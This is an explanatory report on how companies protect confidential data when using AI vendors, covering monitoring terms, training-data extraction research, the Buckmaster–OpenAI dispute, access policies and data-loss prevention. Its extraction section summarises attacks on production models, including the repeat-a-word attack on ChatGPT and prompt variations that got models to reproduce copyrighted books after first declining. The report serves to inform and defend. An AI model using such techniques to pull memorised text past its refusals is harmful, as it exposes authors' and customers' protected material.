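Both systems should be safer than ordinary ZDR, because the older checks examine each request separately. The gain is clearest when the customer and the vendor want the same thing, as with a stolen key or an agent that breaks into the company's own database. Unlike a reviewer at Anthropic, the customer's staff also know which engineer was supposed to be testing a lock that week.

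This arrangement gives up some of the safety of the 30-day rule. The vendor can no longer read a suspicious session and judge it for itself, which matters most when the customer is dishonest or careless. Under EFS, Anthropic also doesn't use the stored data to train its safety classifiers, so when one customer discovers an attack, the discovery may do less to protect the others. The loss is hard to measure, but some regulated companies wouldn't have accepted the 30-day rule. Their traffic on older models or with other vendors wouldn't have had Anthropic's long-term monitoring anyway.

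Gogia thinks such systems can be designed, but that verifying them is the hard part. Customers can now do some of the verification themselves. Under the 30-day rule, eligible customers can add audit logs from Anthropic that record access to their retained data. A customer that owns the storage can also keep its own log of every time the monitoring software reads a record. The customer could see an unexpected burst of reading in that log, but not what the software did with the text afterwards.

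Customers have less evidence about whether the monitoring works. Several large companies praise EFS in Anthropic's announcement, but many of them helped design it, and neither vendor's announcement gives a detection rate or reports an outside test. A security team that receives no alerts for six months can't tell whether nobody misused the account or the software failed to detect misuse.

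## Whether vendors learn from their customers' data

Engineers' prompts show what their company is building, where they get stuck and which of the model's answers they reject. This information could help a vendor improve its models or plan its own products. Training on customers' data is one of four ways a vendor could learn from them, but it is usually the only one customers ask about.

| What the vendor does | Does a no-training promise rule it out? | What else restricts it |
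|---|---|---|
| Trains a model on customer content | Yes, unless the customer opts in | The duty of confidence |
| Studies metadata, such as which features staff use | No | Very little |
| Lets staff or contractors read conversations | No | Access rules, the duty of confidence and zero data retention |
| Notices which products its customers build | No | The duty of confidence, but only for what it learns from customer content |

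The vendors say most about training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they don't train on enterprise data (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). They say less about metadata, and Microsoft expressly allows itself to compile statistics for forecasting. OpenAI lets staff read customer data only for purposes such as support and abuse investigations. A reviewer who reads the sensor maker's firmware for one of those purposes learns the design, even though this doesn't change a model's weights. The duty of confidence forbids the vendor to exploit that knowledge, but a customer would struggle to prove two years later that it had done so.

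A vendor can also have software read the content and report only totals. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Some results needed only metadata, such as the share of active users on Business and Enterprise plans who had used Codex in the previous 28 days (17.3%). For other results, an automated classifier assigned requests to categories such as code implementation, data analysis or research, and the researchers didn't read the messages. To estimate how long each task would have taken a person, they used only personal accounts whose owners had allowed training on their data.

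Such a classifier would probably file the sensor maker's request under code implementation, a category too broad to reveal anything about the firmware. But the categories could be much finer. If one were "firmware for pressure sensors" and only three customers fell into it, a product planner could learn a good deal about those three from the total.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lists the permitted uses of customer content, and a study of how people work doesn't clearly fit any of them. OpenAI could reply that anonymised totals aren't customer content, although it had to process customer content to produce them. A customer that objects to such studies should ask for a clause about them, because a promise not to train on its content doesn't settle whether they are allowed.

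### Fears that vendors will compete with their customers

Forlini reports that some executives worry OpenAI and Anthropic will build products that compete directly with theirs. Many security experts told her that vendors may have subtler ways to learn how their customers operate than training on their data.

In software, AI vendors already compete with some of their customers. Anthropic sells its models to Cursor, which makes a code editor, and competes with it through Claude Code. Cursor's growth was public, so Anthropic could have seen that programmers would pay for such tools without using Cursor's prompts. A sensor company faces less risk of such competition, because an AI vendor would need factories and customers in the car industry to copy its business.

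Amazon faced a similar complaint before AI vendors did. In 2020 the European Commission accused it of using non-public data about independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own retail business. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it made a binding commitment not to use the data this way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms restrict what customers may build with their models, but place no matching limit on what the vendors may build. A large software company could try to negotiate one, such as a rule barring the vendor's product planners from seeing figures for individual customers.

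### Nadella's Reverse Information Paradox

On 12 July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay on X called "The Reverse Information Paradox". The title refers to an argument the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962 while explaining why markets invest too little in invention.

Arrow's paradox is a problem for sellers of ideas. Suppose an inventor offers to sell the sensor maker a way to halve its chips' power use. The company won't pay until it knows the idea, but once the inventor explains it, the company can use it without paying. A patent partly solves this, because the inventor can explain the idea and still forbid the company to use it.

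In Nadella's version, the buyer takes the risk. He says a company gets better results from a model if it supplies more of its own knowledge, so besides paying money, it reveals what makes it distinctive. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* quotes his description of what leaks, which he calls "exhaust": staff's prompts, agents' use of tools and, above all, staff's corrections to wrong answers. He adds that the seller learns more and more about the buyer, who learns little about what the seller is learning.

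Nadella has a point about corrections. Suppose the coding agent sets a wait of 5 milliseconds for a chip to wake, and the engineer changes it to 40 because the chip is slow in the cold. That edit may record something that isn't in any manual, and it shows exactly where the model was wrong, which makes it useful for training.

But the edit is customer content, which the vendor has promised under enterprise terms not to train on. For enterprise customers, the essay describes what would happen if the vendor broke that promise or the customer opted in. It applies more directly to consumer accounts, and it also applies to feedback, which OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to use. A correction that an engineer submits through a feedback form may therefore have less protection than the same correction typed into the conversation.

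The two paradoxes also differ in timing, because Arrow's seller has to reveal the idea before a sale, while an AI customer can sign a contract before revealing its knowledge. In principle, a contract can therefore solve Nadella's problem, but the customer can't easily tell whether the vendor is keeping to it. PPC Land notes that Nadella offers no measurement of how much knowledge passes to vendors.

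Nadella recommends that companies write private "evals" (tests of how well a model does their own work), keep their records of corrections, train or tune models inside their own boundary, and stay able to switch vendors. The sensor maker could do some of this cheaply. For example, it could test whether a rival model is good enough on 50 old firmware faults with known fixes, and no vendor would need to keep that set permanently. Training its own models would be much harder for a company of that size, and Nadella doesn't explain in the essay how a small company would manage it.

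*Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Microsoft sells what Nadella recommends and has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ProMarket, Microsoft's cloud service Azure charges by use for the storage and machinery a company needs to train models on its own data, and a company that builds this up depends more on Azure whichever model it uses. Microsoft also has its own models, and Nadella said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that Microsoft wanted models it could license to enterprises for them to keep improving.

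In an essay, Nadella criticises AI developers for reserving the right to learn from customers while forbidding customers to train models on the outputs. Microsoft's Office terms contain a similar but narrower ban, which the company spelled out only two months before the essay. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* adds that roughly half the data chiefs in a 2024 survey had paused or restricted use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant over the same fear of exposing company data.

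Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, made a similar argument on television that month. Palantir also has a commercial interest in this argument, because it markets its Foundry platform as a way to use any model without exposing a company's know-how. These interests are a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from a competitor, though they don't make either executive wrong.

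### How training could expose a secret

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the training text. If that text includes the sensor maker's firmware, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce the firmware, and a later user might obtain it with the right prompt. Training can also pass on the technique that made the firmware work, even if the model never reproduces the code.

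In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asks what vendors mean when they say that data is "used to improve model performance". He offers three hypothetical cases. An API key gets into a coding session, and the model later gives it to a stranger who asks for one. A founder discusses a company's future plans with ChatGPT, and six months later a competitor asks it what that company will do next. A researcher partly solves a famous problem with ChatGPT's help, and a later model helps someone else finish it first. Someone at OpenAI told Willison that the company works hard to prevent the first case, which it calls "regurgitation", but wouldn't describe how.

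Researchers can measure the first kind of exposure fairly well. A model memorises a passage when it stores it from its training data and can later reproduce it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a passage extractably memorised if an adversary who can't see the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. They call it discoverably memorised if the model continues it correctly when a tester who already has the training text supplies the beginning. Tests for discoverable memorisation usually find more, because the tester knows what to ask for.

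Models often choose their words partly at random, so one failed attempt proves little. If a prompt produces the passage with probability *p* each time, then *n* independent attempts produce it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%. If *p* is one in a million, the same 1,000 attempts have a 0.1% chance.

*p* falls quickly as a passage gets longer, because the model has to get every token (a word or part of a word) right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and an attacker would need about 135 attempts for an even chance of extracting it. At 0.5 per token, the probability is below one in a thousand trillion, too low for repeated attempts to be practical. A model therefore reproduces a long passage word for word only when it has learned the passage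 very well.

The attacker also has to recognise the secret. A stolen API key is easy to test by trying it, but a competitor that extracted 50 tokens of plausible sensor firmware couldn't easily tell whether they came from the sensor maker's code or the model had made them up.

### What extraction experiments have found

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known early attack in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, picked 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data. Some of these included people's names and contact details.

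Two years later, Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training data instead. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of this data for about $200 in fees. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant, which hid the memorised text from ordinary users without removing it.

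More recent work has mostly used books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave models short passages and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 50 tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The share was much smaller for most of the other books tested.

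Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without any trick, and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not comply at first, so the researchers tried many variations of the prompt until one worked. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced only 4% before refusing to continue. Vendors have since replaced all four models, and newer ones may behave differently.

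A model is probably less likely to recite firmware than Harry Potter, which is copied and quoted all over the web, so a model may see each passage many times in training. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model also has limited storage capacity, which a file that appears once must share with the rest of the training data. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which adds up to far less than the text that developers train them on.

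Text from a single customer can still be repetitive. Carlini and colleagues extracted an 87-character string that appeared ten times in GPT-2's training data, all in one document. A password or a chip's internal name could easily appear that often in a repository. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2025) found in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* that a slightly altered copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. A coding agent that repairs a file in 30 rounds leaves many slightly different versions of it in the transcript, so a vendor that trained on such transcripts would need to remove near-duplicates as well as exact duplicates.

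The risk also rises if the vendor trains a model on the same data several times, as developers often do when they fine-tune on a small set of examples. An attacker who already has part of a document can use it to prompt the model for the rest. A former contractor who kept the first page of the supplier's specifications would have a much better prompt than a stranger.

These experiments measure only whether a model reproduces text, so they wouldn't detect a model that had learned a method from a customer's files and applied it in different words, as in Willison's third case.

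### The dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI

A similar case arose in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on the equations that describe how fluids move. They wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. They used several AI models and put their unpublished drafts into Codex throughout. On 15 August they obtained a blow-up result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, under a smooth outside force.

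On 8 September OpenAI published a proof for the harder Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. It too used a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes why Buckmaster was suspicious. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed the approach, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else who was using it. In a call two days before publication, he asked OpenAI's staff whether their model had trained on his Codex sessions or had access to them. They said the model didn't look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. "I do not know whether our data was used," he wrote, adding that he was accusing no one.

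Buckmaster and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, also disagree about whether Bubeck tried to remove Alpöge as an author. Bubeck denies it but has apologised for asking why Buckmaster would ruin his career, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. This dispute has little bearing on where the model's ideas came from.

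OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, and set agents to work on all those still open. It gave different groups of agents the official versions of each problem, including those that allow an outside force. About 100 agents first settled a version of the Euler question without an outside force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and they found the proof 88 hours after the start. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and states that "no specific user data was accessed". It says it can't rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

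A day later, OpenAI made a stronger claim to The New York Times. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the company as saying it was "impossible" for anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months to have affected the system, even through training. That period begins in early July, so it includes the August breakthrough but leaves out most of the project. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI was sure about the recent prompts but not about the older ones, which could have reached the new model through an earlier round of training.

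Removing names and email addresses from data protects people's privacy, but it does little to protect confidential technical information, because a mathematical lemma or a piece of firmware works just as well without its author's name.

The similar approach is weak evidence that OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on it. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and with around 10,000 working on Navier–Stokes, they might well have found a little-used method. The agents solved a different version of the Euler problem, which also counts in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly, but Live Science reports that Buckmaster disputes this.

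OpenAI's account also warrants some caution. Bubeck told Alpöge in his first message that the model had needed "very little human input", but OpenAI itself describes people choosing easier problems to start with, moving agents between problems and using Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another. Outsiders should therefore rely on records rather than summaries, although this discrepancy doesn't suggest that anyone used the drafts.

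Several records could help settle the question:

1. **The account.** Live Science couldn't establish whether Buckmaster used Codex as an individual or under an enterprise agreement. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that by default OpenAI may train on Codex content only from personal accounts. Buckmaster paid from his research funds, but a professor can buy either kind of plan that way.
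2. **The training data.** OpenAI could search everything that went into the model, and into the earlier models it was built from, for passages from the drafts. If OpenAI had rewritten the material or turned it into practice problems, a search for exact text would miss it, so the company would also need records of where its derived data came from.
3. **The agents' logs.** These would show when the agents first used the method and what they had read just before. If they found it in a published paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the case against OpenAI would look much weaker.
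4. **Access logs.** OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody looked at the pair's prompts. A complete log of staff access to their accounts could confirm this.

OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, and later the proof. The prompts would show what people told the agents, but not what the model had already learned. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. Outside investigators could examine these records without making other users' data public.

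The significance of the result would depend on Buckmaster's contract with OpenAI. If he had a personal account with training switched on, OpenAI could have trained on the drafts without breaking its terms. Training on them would have been a breach if he had a business account and hadn't agreed to it.

Rumours can also guide a vendor without any customer data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a similar one. Knowing that a solution probably exists helps a rival decide where to spend its money. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to finish a project before the people who started it, and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas as a result. Willison sees the same thing in computer security,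 where a rumour of a software flaw can be enough for agents to find it. If a competitor hears that the sensor maker has halved its chips' power use, it can set its own agents to look for a way to do the same, and no clause in an AI vendor's contract would prevent that.

### Whether vendors have broken their promises

There appears to be no publicly documented case of OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft training on an enterprise customer's content in breach of its terms, and no breach has been proven in the Buckmaster dispute. Joseph Perla, chief executive of the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios that all the labs "read your chats and copy ideas" every day, but Smithsonian Magazine, which repeats the remark, gives no evidence for it.

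Other disputes have been about what new terms would allow. In July 2026 the marketing-software company HubSpot published an update to its terms and withdrew it within four days. Customers had asked how a setting for training AI models interacted with a feature that used data from their accounts to build a shared commercial dataset. They could object because HubSpot had published the terms, which customers could not do if a vendor secretly broke its terms.

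The lack of documented cases is therefore only modest evidence that vendors keep their promise not to train on business customers' data. Deliberately breaking that promise would involve many employees, any of whom might report it, and would put a large part of the vendor's revenue at risk. These are good reasons to expect vendors to keep it, but they apply less to mistakes. Staff might not notice, for example, if a faulty filter let data from some business accounts into a training set.

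A customer can test for such mistakes. Researchers who study memorisation plant random strings called canaries in training data and later check whether the model can complete them. The sensor maker could put a comment containing a random 12-digit number in its firmware, keep the file off the web and away from other vendors, and ask each new model to finish the comment. A random guess would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the vendor had trained on the file or that someone had leaked it. A wrong answer would be only weak evidence that the vendor hadn't trained on it, because a model usually doesn't memorise a number it has seen only once. Repeating the comment in 20 files would make memorisation more likely, but the company still couldn't test models that the vendor uses only internally.

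## Which staff may use which tools on which data

A company has more control over what its staff send to a vendor than over what the vendor does with it afterwards. It exercises that control through an access policy, a set of rules on which staff may use which AI tools on which data.

The simplest policy is a table with a row for each class of data and a column for each tool. Each cell contains yes, no, or yes on some condition. Roles add a third dimension, because a project engineer and a salesperson may need different permissions for the same file and tool. A company with five classes of data, four tools and three roles has 60 decisions to make, although most are obvious.

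Each column has to specify the product, the account, the model and whether zero data retention (ZDR) applies, because the vendor's promises depend on all four. When the vendor changes its terms, someone has to reconsider every cell in that column.

### A policy for the sensor maker

The table below would suit the engineers working on the sensor maker's unreleased product. It assumes that the chat tool and the coding agent are both covered by business contracts with a duty of confidence.

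| Data | Personal account | Business chat | Coding agent with ZDR | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public: published manuals and data sheets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal: schedules, routine meeting notes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential: unreleased firmware, designs, prices | No | Yes | Yes, with outside connections switched off | Yes |
| Suppliers' material under an NDA | No | Only if the NDA allows it | Only if the NDA allows it | Yes, for staff the NDA covers |
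| Credentials | No | No | No | No |

The company forbids staff from entering credentials even into the model on its own server, because fixing code rarely requires a real password and anyone who can read the server's logs could use a password recorded there. Staff may give that model the supplier's specifications because they stay inside the company, though a strict NDA could still limit the number of copies.

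Staff in other roles have less access. Engineers on other projects may not use any tool on this product's firmware, since they have no reason to see it. Salespeople may use the business chat on the prices they already handle, but the coding agent only on public material.

Many requests contain several classes of data. The company allows such a request only if the employee making it may use that tool on every item in it. In a chat, the items are whatever the employee types or attaches. With an agent, the company has to count every file the agent can open, because the employee doesn't know in advance which ones it will read.

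The sensor maker could decide four requests as follows.

1. A project engineer asks the coding agent to repair the firmware. The project folder also holds the supplier's specifications, and the NDA doesn't allow the sensor maker to share them with an AI vendor. The engineer may go ahead once someone has moved the specifications elsewhere or blocked the agent from reading them.
2. An engineer wants to summarise a recorded design meeting at home, on a personal chatbot account that offers a newer model. The recording describes the unreleased product, so the company refuses and points the engineer to the business chat. One of Samsung's three incidents in 2023 began with much the same task.
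3. A salesperson asks to use the coding agent to build a program that compares every customer's prices. The company refuses but asks an engineer to build the program.
4. A test engineer wants to give the coding agent an error log that contains a working password. The engineer has to replace the password with a placeholder first. If the log has already gone out, the company changes the password.

The third decision shows why the company needs roles in the same table as data and tools. The salesperson may see the prices and may use the agent on other material, and an engineer may use the agent on the prices. The company objects only to a salesperson using the agent on the prices, because the resulting program could reach the whole sales team before anyone checks who can open it. If the company kept one list of approved tools and another of who may see which data, both would permit the request.

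### The bans of 2023 and what replaced them

In early 2023, companies had few approved AI tools. ChatGPT had no business version yet, so employers mostly told staff to keep company information out of it.

Some companies warned staff about AI tools, while others restricted or banned them. Gordon (2023), in *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT*, reports that Amazon warned employees in January 2023 against uploading information to services like ChatGPT. JPMorgan and Bank of America reportedly banned staff from using ChatGPT. In May, Apple restricted its use by some workers and also asked staff not to use GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's tool for writing code. Apple feared that workers might accidentally upload confidential information, according to an internal document and unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. Apple didn't immediately comment.

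Gordon links the banks' bans to concerns about data privacy but quotes neither bank. The banks may have had other reasons. For example, banks have to keep records of much of their business communication, and those records would not include chats on a personal account.

Vendors responded with products that companies could approve. By May 2023, OpenAI had introduced a mode that didn't permanently save chats, and it was working on "ChatGPT Business". IBM had announced a service that kept customers' data private. Microsoft was reportedly preparing a private version of OpenAI's software that might cost ten times as much as the ordinary version.

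Banks then put their own interfaces in front of the vendors' models. According to Fortune (2025), by June 2025 Goldman Sachs had an in-house assistant that gave staff access to several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan also offered internal tools. An employer that owns the interface can log and filter prompts, and can remove one vendor's model without taking the whole tool away from staff.

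### Limits on particular models in 2026

By 2026 the large companies had business contracts, and their new restrictions applied to individual models. Anthropic's 30-day rule was the immediate cause in several cases.

Microsoft limited employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within a day of the rule. Babu (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, cites a report in The Verge that Microsoft had told employees its lawyers were evaluating the new retention terms because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* adds that if Anthropic's safety systems flagged a conversation, its contents might become accessible to a rival company during an investigation. This reasoning comes from unnamed sources, as Microsoft didn't immediately answer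 Reuters' questions.

The restriction soon had no effect because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, after a US export control order limited access by foreign nationals (Willing, 2026, *Fable 5's Double Exposure*). The model returned later. Microsoft also ended its staff's licences for Claude Code on 30 June, but Windows Central describes that decision as not directly related, so it shouldn't count as evidence that Microsoft was worried about secrets.

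Three more companies followed in September. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms had begun to demand new guarantees or to reduce or end their use of the models. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) summarises the details:

- Nvidia, the chipmaker, limits Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and relies on its own Nemotron models for internal work.
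- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works largely for the US government, has barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.
- Palantir has pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable promise of ZDR before it makes Anthropic's models available through its own software.

The reported reason in all three cases is fear that Anthropic or OpenAI could misuse customers' intellectual property. None of the companies immediately commented to Reuters. The accounts also differ on Palantir. According to TMTPost's *英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型*, a short Chinese summary of the same report, Palantir had already persuaded Anthropic to give an irrevocable promise for all its models. Such a promise would be stronger than ordinary ZDR because Anthropic couldn't withdraw it when releasing a new model, as it did with other customers' ZDR in June.

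Nvidia and Palantir also had commercial reasons for caution. Nvidia makes Nemotron and would probably use it internally even if it fully trusted Anthropic. The two companies also sell an alternative together. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* announces that Palantir will offer Nemotron to US agencies on networks cut off from the outside. Reuters reported that Microsoft was using customers' concerns to promote isolated cloud environments and its own AI. These interests would have given the companies a reason to let reporters hear about their fears, even if the fears were sincere.

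One plausible reason for Booz Allen's narrow ban, though the reports don't give it, is that a vendor's systems are likely to flag cybersecurity work. The vendor's investigators would then read the material Booz Allen most wants to keep confidential.

Some customers also worry about metadata, which ZDR does not cover. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that they are uneasy about how little they know of what it contains. OpenAI says it uses metadata only to understand how customers use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises such data.

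Microsoft barred staff from using the tool on any data while its lawyers read the new terms, which corresponds to closing a whole column in the sensor maker's table. Nvidia and Booz Allen closed only some cells, so staff could still use the tool for work where a leak would do little damage, but they had to judge how sensitive each task was.

### Limits by role and by place

In October 2026 Goldman Sachs updated its internal guidance to limit Claude Code and GitHub to engineers. "Strats", who combine trading, quantitative research and programming, also keep their access, according to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Developers make up more than 12,000 of the bank's roughly 47,000 staff. All staff can still use the bank's in-house assistant.

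Traders had been using the tools to monitor clients' trades, model market movements and prepare written material. In July the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had spoken approvingly of tools that traders and bankers built and then passed to engineers to improve. Butcher suggests in *As Goldman Sachs restricts vibe coding, developers express how annoying it is* that the limit took effect some months before the press reported it, which is hard to reconcile with the October date. The bank may have tightened its rules in stages.

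A Goldman spokesperson gave Bloomberg a general reason, saying that the bank experiments with tools, assesses "productivity and risk management" among other factors, and then gives the tools to those best suited to use them. The spokesperson didn't mention confidentiality, but an unnamed senior developer at the bank told Butcher that data sensitivity was one problem. The developer also cited the large number of tools and the fact that individuals owned tools that might circulate within a team.

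State of AI offers its own explanation, which is an inference. A coding agent typically has the same access as the person who runs it, so on a trader's machine it may be able to open client information. Engineers' code usually goes through review and testing before anyone relies on it, but a trader's script may not. A developer at JPMorgan described a similar weakness to Butcher, saying that staff outside technology who build programs with AI leave out authentication, which checks who a user is, and entitlements, which determine what that user may see. A pricing tool without them would show every client's prices to anyone who opened it, even if the AI vendor handled the data perfectly.

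Goldman had also removed Claude from its internal platform for bankers in Hong Kong in April, after consulting Anthropic and reading its contract with the company strictly, according to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*. Anthropic said that it had never officially supported Claude in Hong Kong, and State of AI reports that JPMorgan made the same change in June. The banks' concern was whether their contracts allowed the use at all, regardless of how sensitive the data was. An engineer at the sensor maker may therefore have to leave the coding agent switched off, even for public files, when travelling somewhere the contract doesn't cover.

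### Running a model in-house

A company that distrusts every vendor's promises can host an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer lets others download) on its own servers, so that its prompts never reach an AI vendor. The developer also can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Ashish Nagar, who runs LevelAI, a customer-service AI company that competes with public providers, told Willing that companies shouldn't depend on such providers for critical resources because "this stuff can be cut off anytime".

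The main drawback of open models is lost capability. Forlini writes that companies that run them may lack the most advanced abilities in areas such as coding and financial analysis. NVIDIA argues that strong open models can match frontier capabilities when combined with software adapted to a particular field, but it sells the chips that they run on. The sensor maker could check this claim by testing an open model and the best commercial model on the 50 old firmware faults from its private test set. If the open model repairs 45 and the commercial model repairs 48, the difference may not matter, but if the open model repairs only 25, engineers will want the commercial one.

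Self-hosting also requires upkeep. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the security consultancy Optiv, described self-hosting to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility". The company has to buy and maintain the machines, install security updates, decide who may read the logs, and replace the model when a better one appears. It also has to check for misuse itself, because no vendor is monitoring the traffic.

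In an example with invented figures, subscriptions for the sensor maker's 200 engineers cost $144,000 a year. A self-hosted system might cost $210,000 a year: $100,000 for hardware, $90,000 for half of a specialist's time, and $20,000 for electricity and support. If each engineer also loses ten minutes a week because the self-hosted model is weaker, the lost time would add about $123,000, at $80 an hour over 46 working weeks. The total would be about $333,000, more than twice the cost of the subscriptions.

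The company doesn't need to move everyone, though. If only 20 engineers handle suppliers' specifications, it could buy a much smaller system for those files and keep the commercial agent for the rest. A small model can even run on a cheap desktop machine, although the most advanced models can't.

Self-hosting also protects less than it appears to if the company installs an agent with internet access. The model sends nothing out, but the agent can still leak data when it searches the web or posts to an outside issue tracker. An air-gapped network, which has no connection to unsecured networks, prevents this, but engineers who use one lose access to online documentation and have to carry updates in by hand.

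### Measuring how far staff comply

Researchers and security companies measure compliance in three ways, and people often quote their figures as if they were interchangeable.

Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks company data, reports that 39.7% of the data staff enter into AI tools is sensitive, up from 10.7% in an early measurement. Its definition of sensitive data includes source code and research material. The figure is a share of data, not of staff, so a few engineers who send whole repositories could account for much of it. If the sensor maker's engineers send firmware to the approved coding agent, they are following the policy, but the firmware is still sensitive. Some of the increase may therefore come from employers who approved business tools and encouraged staff to use them for real work.

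LayerX, which sells security software for web browsers, publishes figures on **the share of use on personal accounts**, and Verizon's 67% figure for non-corporate accounts is another example. These figures come closer to measuring shadow AI, which is work done with AI tools or accounts the employer hasn't authorised. But they don't show what people typed, so an engineer who asks a personal chatbot to recommend a restaurant counts the same as one who pastes in firmware.

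Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a report for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Almost half of the employees surveyed admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting company information into public tools. A survey can cover AI use on personal phones, which traffic monitoring misses. But some people won't admit to breaking a rule, and others don't know the rule.

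The first two measures come from companies that profit when employers worry about leaks, and they sampled only employers who already monitor their staff. Those employers may have more secrets than average, or stricter rules. KPMG also sells advice on managing AI, although the university's researchers had less reason to exaggerate than a company that sells monitoring software. All three suggest that unapproved use is common, but none measures how often it gives a valuable secret to a vendor with no duty to protect it, which is what the sensor maker needs to know.

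### How data-loss prevention inspects prompts

Engineers can forget a policy, so many companies also use data-loss prevention (DLP) software. It may run in the browser, on the laptop or at a gateway, and it inspects prompts before the vendor receives them. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in three stages.

1. Pattern matching looks for text with a fixed form, such as API keys and card numbers. It takes less than a thousandth of a second.
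2. Named entity recognition uses a language model trained on company data to find sensitive names from their context, such as the internal name of a project.
3. The software compares the prompt with a knowledge graph, which is a map of the company's internal terms and how they relate, built from its documents and repositories. This stage is meant to catch a prompt that describes a secret without naming it.

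SafeGPT then blocks the riskiest prompts, asks the user to confirm medium-risk ones, and replaces low-risk details with placeholders. In the paper's example, a developer debugging a login error pastes in a live API key. The software blocks the prompt and displays the reason, and the developer replaces the key and gets help. The sensor maker would want the same protection for the test engineer's log.

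According to the paper's summary, SafeGPT flags 87% of sensitive prompts (recall) and fewer than 12% of harmless ones (the false-positive rate), and 92% of the prompts it flags are sensitive (precision). The paper's results tables don't support these figures.

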